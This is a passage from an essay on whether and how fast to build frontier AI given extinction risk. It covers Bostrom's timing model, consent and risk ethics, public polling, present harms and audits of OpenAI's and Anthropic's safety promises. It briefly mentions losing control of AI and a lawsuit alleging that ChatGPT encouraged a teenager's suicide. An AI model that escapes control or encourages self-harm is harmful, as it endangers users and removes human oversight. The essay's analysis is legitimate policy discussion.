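| --- | --- |
| AI ends all deaths; only living people count | 0.7 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.07 points |
| There is an even chance that AI ends all deaths, and otherwise it prevents none | 0.4 points |
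| The catastrophe kills half of humanity | 1.5 points |
| Extinction would also prevent ten future lives for every living person | 0.07 points |
| AI prevents no deaths but makes everyone's life twice as good | 1.25 points |

As the last row shows, perhaps surprisingly, a large and immediate improvement in ordinary life would be a stronger reason to hurry than an end to death. If people have 40 years left on average and AI would double the value of each, they can look forward to the equivalent of 80 ordinary years. With a year's delay, they would each lose the equivalent of one ordinary year, or 1.25 percent of the total. If AI made life only a tenth better, the threshold would be about 0.2 points.

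The years it would take for cures to reach patients weaken the case for building AI less than critics often suggest, because delaying AI would delay the cures too. If AI arrived in 2030 and its cures in 2038, delaying AI by a year would move the cures to 2039, and people they would have saved would die in the meantime. The acceptable chance of catastrophe is lower if the cures might never come, or if ordinary research and less capable AI would have found them anyway.

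The case for delaying frontier AI depends mainly on how much risk the delay would remove. Someone who puts the total risk at 3 percent, and thinks a year's work would bring it down to 1, has a strong reason to wait. If they put it at 50 percent and thought nothing would ever reduce it, they would have no reason to wait a year, though they might have a good reason never to build. The total matters only because a delay can't remove more risk than there is, so a person who puts the chance of extinction at 0.01 percent should favour speed unless they expect AI to save very few lives.

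Assuming Hubinger's 10 percent risk estimate is exact, a two-year delay would have to remove about 1.5 percentage points of risk to be justified if AI would have ended all deaths, and 0.15 points if it would have prevented a tenth of them. If safety work during the delay cut the risk to 8 percent, waiting would be right in both cases. If the risk fell only to 9.5 percent, waiting would be wrong in the first case and right in the second.

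Amodei's position makes sense on this arithmetic. Even if the medical benefits are as large as he expects, slowing down is worthwhile if the extra alignment work reduces the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points a year. *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) reports that he has put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at about 25 percent. Compared with that estimate, 0.7 points is a small reduction, even if many of those outcomes would fall short of extinction.

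People who count all future generations may expect many more than ten future lives for each living person. Their threshold is then close to zero, and their reason to limit the delay is the chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, ends humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity. It also implies that developers who care mainly about their own survival should accept more risk than humanity should, so better safety techniques could tempt them to launch sooner.

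### Bostrom's model

Bostrom became known partly for arguing that preventing human extinction should be a global priority, so his 2026 paper surprised many readers. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. 170,000 people die each day, and everyone now alive will eventually die, but superintelligence might change that.

In his simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

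(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

That version compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, and works out how long they should wait to maximise life expectancy. These are some of his results:

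| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

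Waits are short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and also when it is very slow, because waiting longer would add little safety.

In Bostrom's model, caring less about distant years makes waiting more attractive, and so does assuming that a person's thousandth year is worth less than their fiftieth. The hope of a better life usually makes waiting less attractive. When he adds all three, the 8-month wait in the table becomes 1.1 years.

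He also separates the time it takes to develop AGI from any pause before deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. In one scenario, the risk starts at 20 percent and falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then at 25 percent for a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause in that scenario is 1.3 years. He calls his approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and advises moving quickly to AGI and being ready to pause before deploying it.

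The waits are short largely because the model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year. For people to live an average of 40 more years, that chance has to be 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent. This would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people die late in life, so far fewer would die during a short wait than the model implies.

The difference is large when the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year removes about 2 points of risk. At the model's death rate, and with an 80 percent chance that a launch would succeed, deaths during that year offset about 2 points, so the best wait in the model is only 8 months. At the real death rate of about 0.7 percent, deaths offset only about 0.6 points, and waiting remains worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 6 percent, which takes more than ten years. The best wait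 for a real population would be somewhat shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be years. Using the real death rate matters less when safety research is fast. If the research halves the risk every year, the best wait grows from 2.6 years to about 4.4.

Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on his numbers, but anyone who quotes the paper as showing that even a 20 percent risk justifies waiting only a few months is relying on them.

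### Objections to the model

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper counts only people alive today and considers mainly their well-being, not what they want. He suggests asking an ordinary person what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He doubts they would accept 20 percent, or even 1 percent. He also criticises Bostrom for not considering whether people have consented to the risk.

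Bostrom answered similar complaints in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks the interests of living people are only one part of a complicated ethics, and that it helps to work out what each part implies by itself. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but the paper sometimes goes beyond that restriction. It states outright that surgery is the appropriate comparison, even though a patient's death in surgery doesn't prevent all future generations from existing.

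A reader in the same discussion measured how much the restriction matters by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. People would still expect to live 1,008 years, compared with 1,120 under the selfish plan. Even slight concern for people not yet born therefore overturns the advice to hurry.

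An average also doesn't show who benefits. Another reader pointed out that, in the simplest model, a plan certain to kill 97 percent of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years each would do as well as a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable. A similar problem arises if the treatments are scarce. If only 3,000 billionaires received them, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. Several readers feared something worse than death, in which a few people with obedient AI permanently dominate everyone else, and a model that gives every year of life a positive value can't represent that outcome.

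Christiano's practical advice is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later, when stopping matters most. He fears that if a company built a very powerful system and then held it back, someone would steal the system or the methods behind it. Bostrom worries more about pausing too early. People might conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse a later one, or work might move to less scrupulous developers. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended.

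Neither can prove his case, but Bostrom's plan depends on companies being able to pause, and it isn't clear that they can. He acknowledges that the leading company is only a few months ahead, which limits how long it could pause alone.

### The case for speed

Waiting does the most harm to people who are old, ill or poor. Someone with advanced cancer, unlike a healthy 20-year-old, can't wait ten years for safer AI. People who find a long delay obviously prudent are often those it would harm least. Bostrom points out that if policy gives extra weight to the worst-off, as many theories of justice recommend, the best launch date is earlier.

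Some advocates of speed add that a government that blocks a cure harms patients as surely as someone who stops a surgeon at gunpoint. Their opponents answer that the disease kills the patient, and that nobody has a right to discoveries that scientists haven't made. This dispute makes no difference to a calculation that only counts deaths. For people who distinguish harming from failing to help, the distinction mostly favours delay, because a company that launches dangerous AI would cause harm, while one that waits would fail to prevent harm from disease.

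Another argument for speed challenges the utilitarian case for delay, which says that extinction would destroy an immense future, so even a tiny cut in the risk outweighs years of lost benefits. That reasoning works for an asteroid, which would leave no civilisation behind, but AI that replaced humanity might build one of its own. If the members of that civilisation could have lives worth living, a strict utilitarian should care about their welfare as much as ours. On this view, the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species that utilitarianism can't justify.

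This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims to care only about the total amount of well-being. They need a reason to expect less of it from AI than from people. For example, AI might not be conscious, or might not value anything that makes life good. Advocates of speed reply that nobody knows whether this is so, and that AI could just as well turn out better than humans. But such deep uncertainty is a reason to wait, because handing over the future can't be undone, and people who wait can still do it later if they learn that it would be a good idea.

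Many people who want a delay aren't strict utilitarians and can agree that they want humanity to survive. Those who make this argument for speed also accept that killing everyone alive would be terrible. Their case therefore rests on the calculation for living people, and it works only if the risk is low or delay would do little to reduce it.

### Deciding without reliable probabilities

Some people think that estimates of extinction risk are too unfounded to use. Basir reports that Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, calls them "just guessing", though she says the risk is not zero. Christiano says that any number he gives is a subjective opinion. Nobody has ever launched a superintelligence, so there is no record to check forecasts against, and two well-informed people can differ tenfold without either making an identifiable error. The calculation also requires estimating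 how much of the risk a year's work would remove, which is harder than estimating the total risk. A cybersecurity specialist quoted by IT Brew would rather people asked who owns the business data they put into AI systems.

This is a good reason not to present the result as a measurement, but the risk still matters because a government that refuses to estimate it must still set a policy. If it chooses full speed to save people alive today, it is acting as though a year of safety work would reduce the risk by less than 0.7 percentage points, or less than 0.07 if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths. People can often say whether they expect a reduction above or below such a threshold, even when they can't defend an exact estimate.

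Expected value, which multiplies each outcome by its probability, also has problems when the outcomes are enormous. If the future might hold trillions of people, a one-in-a-billion change in the chance of extinction can outweigh every disease that now kills people, and almost nobody can distinguish a change that small from no change. Two other kinds of rule are meant to work with less information.

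Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the worst result of building superintelligence is extinction and the worst result of not building it is that life goes on with its present diseases, following maximin means not building it. The rule can be applied without estimating probabilities, but so a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction counts the same as an even chance. It also gives no answer if humanity might die out either way, for instance in a pandemic that superintelligence would have prevented.

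The philosopher John Rawls thought that maximin suited only unusual situations, in which the probabilities are too unreliable to use, the other options have intolerable outcomes, and the people choosing care little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees. AI arguably meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on who is choosing. A healthy person in a rich country may be content with what they have, but a dying patient won't be, and Bostrom in effect argues with his surgery comparison that everyone is in the patient's position.

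Precautionary rules are less absolute. Under a weak version, a lack of proof doesn't justify postponing protective measures. This answers people who would wait for certainty about AI before regulating it, but it leaves open how much protection to require. A strong version requires developers to show that a technology is safe before they release it. Applied evenly, it would also require supporters of a delay to show that the delay is safe, which they can't do while 60 million people die each year. To avoid this deadlock, a legislator has to decide which danger calls for more caution.

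The best reason to be more cautious about AI is that extinction is permanent, while people can end a delay whenever they choose. Each extra year may also bring better evidence about the risk and the benefits. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, which would take away the option of ending it. Lawmakers could guard against that by making any limit on the speed of AI development expire after a year or two unless they voted to renew it.

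## Asking whether those exposed have agreed

Even a calculation that favours building AI leaves out whether the people who could die have accepted the risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has begun to lift and asks the family in the back whether to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver is reckless but at least asks his passengers, whereas Häggström writes that Altman has asked few if any of the 8 billion people whose lives he may be risking.

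We can object to this driver without a theory of consent, because saving five minutes isn't worth the danger. Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack, and that jumping would raise her overall chance of survival by 10 percentage points while giving each of the other three people a 1 percent chance of dying. Jumping would now save more lives on average, but most people would still expect the driver to ask the passengers first.

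Adding up risks also hides how they are divided among people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares exposing one person to a 90 percent chance of death with exposing a hundred people to a 1 percent chance each. The first leads to 0.9 deaths on average and the second to 1, so anyone who simply minimises expected deaths must expose the one person.

The people weighing the risks and benefits may also value the outcomes differently from the people exposed. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. One researcher's estimate is weak evidence, and the essay relies heavily on who in the industry has lived with or married whom. But someone who cares deeply about the welfare of future AI could sincerely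 accept a gamble that most of those exposed would refuse.

### A right not to be put at risk

Smith's *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition* starts with someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man. The gun doesn't fire and the man never finds out, so he suffers no harm. Yet a bystander could rightly have used force to stop it. The natural explanation is that people have a right not to be put at risk, as well as a right not to be harmed.

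That right can't cover every risk. Making toast carries a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, but neighbours have no right to forbid it. An obvious solution is to set a threshold of risk below which the right doesn't apply. A 10 percent chance of extinction would be above almost any threshold, since it is like playing Russian roulette with a ten-chamber revolver aimed at everyone alive. A 0.1 percent chance is harder to classify.

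Smith takes a case from the philosopher David McCarthy in which a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond or a river. The pond would give his one neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, and the river would give each of a million people downstream a 1 in a million chance. A risk threshold between those two figures would protect the neighbour but none of the million, even though the river will probably harm somebody. Because extinction would kill everyone, a 0.1 percent chance of it gives each of the world's 8 billion people the same 1 in 1,000 risk as the neighbour, so anyone who thinks the neighbour has a complaint should think that everyone has one.

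Anyone setting a threshold must also say whether it applies to one model, one company or the whole industry. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction in exchange for continuing with AI. Häggström warns against applying that figure to each release. At 2 percent each, 35 releases would be more likely than not to end in extinction. Even at 0.1 percent each, a hundred releases would carry a combined risk of about 9.5 percent.

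In another case, the roulette player picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in it. The sleeper's chance of dying is 1 in 600,000. Playing is still wrong, and would be even with enough revolvers to make the risk lower than the neighbour's risk from toast. McCarthy explains the difference by intention, because the player means to endanger someone and the person making toast doesn't. AI companies could likewise say that they don't mean to endanger anyone. Smith answers with a man whose toaster is broken, and who will get a slice from someone else if he pulls the trigger. He only wants toast, but he is hardly better than the player who wants to endanger the sleeper.

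Smith's own solution depends on how abnormal circumstances would have to be for the harm to happen. A fatal toaster fire needs some special explanation, such as faulty wiring, but a revolver that fires when there is a bullet in the chamber is working normally. For AI, the reason for a low estimate therefore matters as much as the number. If developers had a well-understood method of controlling superintelligence, and the remaining 0.1 percent was the chance of a freak failure, building it would be more like making toast. But Hubinger has said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Without one, losing control would need no special explanation, and a developer who put the chance at 0.1 percent would be like the man with many revolvers.

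### Exchanging risks fairly

Societies allow driving without asking everyone it endangers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explains this as an exchange in which each driver puts others at risk and accepts the same risk from them. In his view, a person's right not to be put at risk is overridden if the risk is part of an equitable system that works to that person's advantage.

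About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, or roughly 1 in 8,500. For each American, a 0.1 percent chance of extinction is as dangerous as eight and a half years of traffic, and a 10 percent chance is as dangerous as 850 years. Someone might still accept that risk if they gained enough. For a person with 40 years left to live, a 10 percent risk is worth taking only if successful AI would be worth at least four and a half more years of life to them. For a 0.1 percent risk, two more weeks would be enough.

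Drivers expose each other to risk, but a farmer in Malawi doesn't endanger Altman in any comparable way, so she has to get a share of the benefits in return. If the cures reach only people who can pay for them, and she can't, she has been exposed to the risk for nothing.

Compensation is the usual way to correct this. McCarthy argues in *Morality and Risk* that many risks are permissible if whoever imposes them compensates the people exposed, and that this can take the form of a promise to pay if the harm occurs. Nobody would be left to pay or be paid after an extinction, so a company would have to compensate people in advance for the risk itself, perhaps with part of its profits or free access to its medicines. Many people might accept such an offer if the risk were 0.1 percent, but a parent might reasonably refuse any offer if it were 10 percent.

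### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, holds that an action is right if it follows principles nobody could reasonably reject. It compares individuals' complaints one at a time and doesn't add them together. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that contractualists would save one woman from death rather than spare any number of people a headache.

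Contractualists disagree about risk. In a case by Johann Frick, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed, but about 1,000 children will die because it fails to protect them. Ex ante contractualists, who judge complaints by each person's prospects beforehand, choose the riskier vaccine because it is the better bet for every child. Ex post contractualists, who judge complaints by how people actually end up, choose the vaccine that paralyses, because with the other one some child will almost certainly die and have a stronger complaint than anyone with a paralysed leg.

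An AI company might like to borrow Frick's reasoning and tell each person that the risk was in their own interest. But the children all have the same prospects, and people alive today don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that a healthy 20-year-old has 60 years left and little to gain from new medicine. A patient will die this year unless AI provides a cure, which has a 10 percent chance of happening and would give him 20 more years. Holding back would avoid the extinction risk entirely:

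| Chance of extinction | 20-year-old's average loss if the company builds | Patient's average loss if it holds back | Stronger complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6 years | 2 years | The 20-year-old's |
| 0.1% | 3 weeks | 2 years | The patient's |

The complaints are equal at a risk of about 3.3 percent. An ex ante contractualist could therefore condemn building at a risk of 10 percent and demand it at 0.1 percent, if a complaint about not getting help counts as much as one about being endangered. People also differ in what they would give up for a better future. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who chooses for a whole society, and finds that a more patient population would tolerate a higher risk of immediate extinction. Under some assumptions, the planner would accept almost no risk.

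Ex post reasoning is of limited help with extinction risk. It rules out the risky vaccine because somebody is almost certain to die, but a 10 percent chance of extinction leaves a 90 percent chance that AI kills nobody. And if individual complaints can't be added together, 8 billion deaths are no stronger an objection than one. That seems a good reason to think contractualism can't fully account for the ethics of risking extinction.

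Rüger rejects Frick's approach because it makes too much depend on ignorance. He imagines a villain who holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either shoot one of them dead or disfigure the other 25. If everyone can see who would die, contractualists would save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being the one shot. Every hostage then has better prospects under the killing, so Frick has to allow it. Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should matter. Similarly, a company shouldn't get much credit for not knowing whom its technology will hurt.

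### Whether waiting also imposes deaths

Advocates of speed reply that nobody asks dying patients whether they consent to a delay.

Their opponents rely on the distinction between harming people and failing to help them. If a scientist retires a year before she would have found a cure, the patients who die that year can't sue her, though they could sue a factory whose emissions gave them cancer. A company that declines to build superintelligence is in the scientist's position.

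A law against building frontier AI is a harder case, because the government would be stopping someone else from helping, like the gunman who stops a surgeon. But police may stop an ambulance from driving through a crowd, even if the patient dies, because the patient has no right to be rescued by putting the crowd in such danger. A ban is like stopping that ambulance if the chance of extinction is 10 percent, but if the chance is 0.1 percent, building AI may be more like driving an ambulance through a red light, which the law allows.

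Even people who accept the distinction usually think a good enough reason can override it. McCarthy, for example, thinks a dying person may take a stranger's medicine without permission. The distinction also doesn't excuse a government from listening to patients. But patients can vote and campaign against a law that delays AI, and they have no comparable power over a company's decision to go ahead.

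### What could count as agreement

Medical consent is a poor model for a project that affects everyone. Häggström points out that no large project would go ahead if each person had a veto, and that without one, some people can't opt out, so their consent isn't real. He thinks AI companies need collective, democratic consent instead. Schiff and a colleague at Purdue University distinguish explicit consent from tacit consent, which people give by going along with something, and from hypothetical consent, which they would give under suitable conditions.

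Using an AI product is at most tacit consent, and that consent doesn't cover the risk of extinction. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe accepts only OpenAI's terms of service, and giving up ChatGPT wouldn't make them any safer. Investors who buy shares agree to risk their own money, which doesn't entitle them to accept a risk to other people's lives.

Elections come closer to consent. Häggström asks for campaigns in which AI risk is central and for voters who understand it, and in August 2025 he found neither. By October 2026, data centres had become a prominent issue in major midterm races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). That is a start, but a voter may oppose a data centre because of electricity prices rather than AI risk. Americans are also only about 4 percent of the people exposed.

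A law that licensed frontier development after a public debate would be the best evidence of agreement that one country could give, since legislators would have to answer for it and could repeal it. The absence of a law is much weaker evidence, because legislatures are often slow or divided, and not passing a law isn't the same as deciding to accept the risk.

Other countries would still have had no say. Yoshua Bengio, the world's most cited AI scientist, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". He also proposed licences, compulsory liability insurance, and proof to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). An international body could represent more of the people exposed. But some of its members would be governments that their own people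 can't vote out, and if every state had a veto, any one could block an agreement the rest wanted.

Agreement may also matter regardless of how likely harm is. Some philosophers think that being at the mercy of someone with unchecked power to endanger you is a wrong in itself. An independent regulator with the power to refuse approval would reduce that wrong, even if it approved most models. A company's promise to be careful wouldn't, because the company can withdraw it.

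### What Americans tell pollsters

The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. The firm's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), includes the descriptions of AI that respondents read before answering. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters and was published by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation.

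Other pollsters have less of a stake in the answer. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll of registered voters. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey of adults, and the Los Angeles Times article reports an Associated Press-NORC poll from the autumn. Gallup (2026) asked about trust.

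| Poll | Question or choice | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | How should "superhuman AI" be developed? | 64% never, or only once it is confirmed safe and controllable (30% never); 16% through normal business or as quickly as possible |
| Balara, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
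| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on more powerful systems, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
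| Gallup, 2026 | Trust businesses to use AI responsibly? | 27% "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 |

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but few want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a mid-September poll, found the same preference. The share who want it to slow down was almost the same in February and October, although the Hugging Face break-in and the companies' own warnings came in between. Gallup's question is about businesses in general, so the Bryson Gillette survey is a better measure of trust in AI companies. Its respondents ranked them fourth among the bodies that should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

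None of these polls amounts to consent or refusal. The AI Policy Institute's voters chose a ban when the alternative was no regulation but rejected it when the alternative was safety standards, so a campaigner could truthfully report either that most preferred a ban or that most didn't. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) shows that 20 percent were unsure when choosing between a ban and no regulation. Some people also support policies that contradict each other. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 52 percent of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavily regulated development.

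Someone who consents to a risk authorises another person to impose it, and can usually change their mind. Answering a poll doesn't give that authorisation, and 2,000 respondents can't waive the rights of everyone else. Polls can still count against a company that claims the public has tacitly agreed, because the company has to explain why most people, when asked, say they want something different.

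### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a statement that would make public agreement a legal condition for developing superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the launch to 22 October, though the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is now dated March 2026.

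The signatories range from Hinton and Bengio to Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts more than 50,000 in total. Safety and public support are separate conditions, so the prohibition would continue if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public didn't want it. The statement doesn't specify whose support would count or how to measure it.

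The survey's organisers overstate its findings. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 percent who supported the status quo of unregulated development. But the survey's own analysis classifies 16 percent as "bought in" to continued development of superhuman AI and another 16 percent as ambiguous. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, said that AI developers hadn't asked humanity whether this was acceptable and that the institute had, but the survey covered only 2,000 Americans.

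The idea predates the statement. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported a 2023 poll of 1,118 Americans in which 63 percent of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, told Vox she found it strange that people discussed how to be careful with AGI but not whether to have it at all.

### Costs that people already bear

Frontier AI has already harmed some people, and authors are among the few who have been compensated. Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books, whose authors had never given permission. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that training AI on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies wasn't. In September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The total is less than a thousandth of the $2 trillion at which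 investors valued Anthropic when its shares began trading.

Data workers signed contracts, though often because they had few other options. Time reported in January 2023 that Kenyans who labelled text for OpenAI through the contractor Sama took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. They read descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture to help OpenAI train ChatGPT to avoid such material, which made it safer for users. The workers Time interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally.

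People who live near a data centre may have no contract with anyone. xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis site before it had an air permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines in spring 2025 and estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, close to mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had polluted air. The company maintained that temporary turbines didn't need a permit, and in July the county approved 15. Other communities may refuse a data centre before it is built. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026 that 49 percent of Americans oppose new data centres in their area.

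Job losses are harder to attribute to AI. Stanford economists led by Erik Brynjolfsson reported in August 2025, using payroll records, that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. That autumn, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole. Both findings could be right if the losses were concentrated among people starting their careers.

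The most serious complaints concern vulnerable users. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him, and OpenAI denied responsibility. That October, the company estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A poor safeguard could affect all of these people, though the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, and ChatGPT may have helped some.

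### Whether present harms should decide the question

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, think harms like these should come first. When an open letter called for a pause in 2023, they and two co-authors replied that it left out exploited workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power, and focused instead on imaginary "powerful digital minds". They wanted regulation to make companies disclose how they built their systems and answer for what those systems produced.

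Their view has a lot in its favour. The victims are identifiable, the harm has happened, and lawmakers know how to require permits, fair pay and compensation. Talk of extinction can also make the companies' products sound more powerful than they are. And if superintelligence isn't coming, the companies lose their main justification, because there is no such danger for a careful builder to reduce. Anthropic would then be an ordinary business that ought to pay for the damage it does.

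The philosopher Seth Lazar replies, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that waiting for harm to appear is a bad policy when a technology changes quickly and reaches billions of people through a software update. He argues that algorithms that discriminate against minorities have done less damage than people feared, partly because researchers predicted the problem and showed how to reduce it. Much of the critics' own best work was therefore about harms that hadn't fully happened yet. But Lazar shares some of their impatience with predictions of doom that ignore the society in which people will use AI, and he thinks that focusing only on the worst outcomes gives no guidance for more likely ones.

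There is also some evidence that one worry doesn't crowd out the other. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 that, in experiments with 10,800 people, reading about existential risk didn't make participants less concerned about AI's immediate harms. The danger of losing control of AI has also been harder to call imaginary since the Hugging Face break-in.

Present harms can't decide the question alone, but they bear on whether the larger gamble is fair. A fair exchange requires companies to share the benefits of AI with the people they endanger, and the authors got their $3,000 per book only after suing. When a company promises that everyone will share in those benefits, a legislator could reasonably ask it to make the promise enforceable in court.

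## Checking what companies do against what they promised

The argument that a careful company should build frontier AI works only if the company really is careful. Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside these companies, but every frontier company has made promises, usually in writing, and outsiders can compare them with what the company did afterwards.

### How to audit a promise

Five checks cover most cases:

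1. Find the original wording and its date. Companies edit old pages, as OpenAI did with its founding statement, so an archived copy is safer than the current one.
2. Look for conditions and escape clauses. A promise to stop when AI becomes too dangerous means little unless someone can tell when that has happened, and it matters who decides.
3. Look for evidence from outside the company. Find out who chose the outsiders, what they could see, and what the company could delete from their findings.
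4. See whether the promise survived once it became costly. Publishing test results is easy until the results are bad.
5. Work out what the company gave up in money, customers or time.

A company that revises a promise hasn't necessarily broken it. Anyone who wrote detailed rules in 2023 for the AI of 2026 was bound to get some wrong. A revision is more suspicious if it loosens a rule shortly before the rule would have applied.

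### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised that over four years the team would get 20 percent of the computing power the company had "secured to date".

The pledge contained a number, which is rare, but the amount was smaller than it sounded. The phrase "to date" meant that OpenAI was pledging a share of only the computing power it had in July 2023. If that computing power had, hypothetically, tripled every year, the pledged amount would have equalled only about 2 percent of the total by July 2025. OpenAI also didn't specify how it would spread the amount over the four years.

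Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Sutskever and Leike had just resigned, and OpenAI had dissolved the team less than a year into its four-year plan. Fortune relied on about half a dozen anonymous sources, but Leike also wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power.

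Alignment research may have continued in other teams, but OpenAI had promised a specific amount of computing power, and it could have answered the reports by publishing how much it had provided. On the available evidence, OpenAI did not keep the promise once other teams wanted the same chips. A director who receives a similar pledge should ask for a yearly account of how much the company has provided.

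### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels of danger, set protections for each level, and committed the company to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could put protections in place. Few companies had ever promised to stop under stated conditions, and the policy became one of the main reasons to believe that Anthropic was building AI carefully.

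In 2023 Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to loosen the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic added that it might lower its protections if any other developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, using the no-difference argument that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In May 2025 it narrowed a security requirement so that it no longer covered some insiders, days before releasing the first model the requirement applied to.

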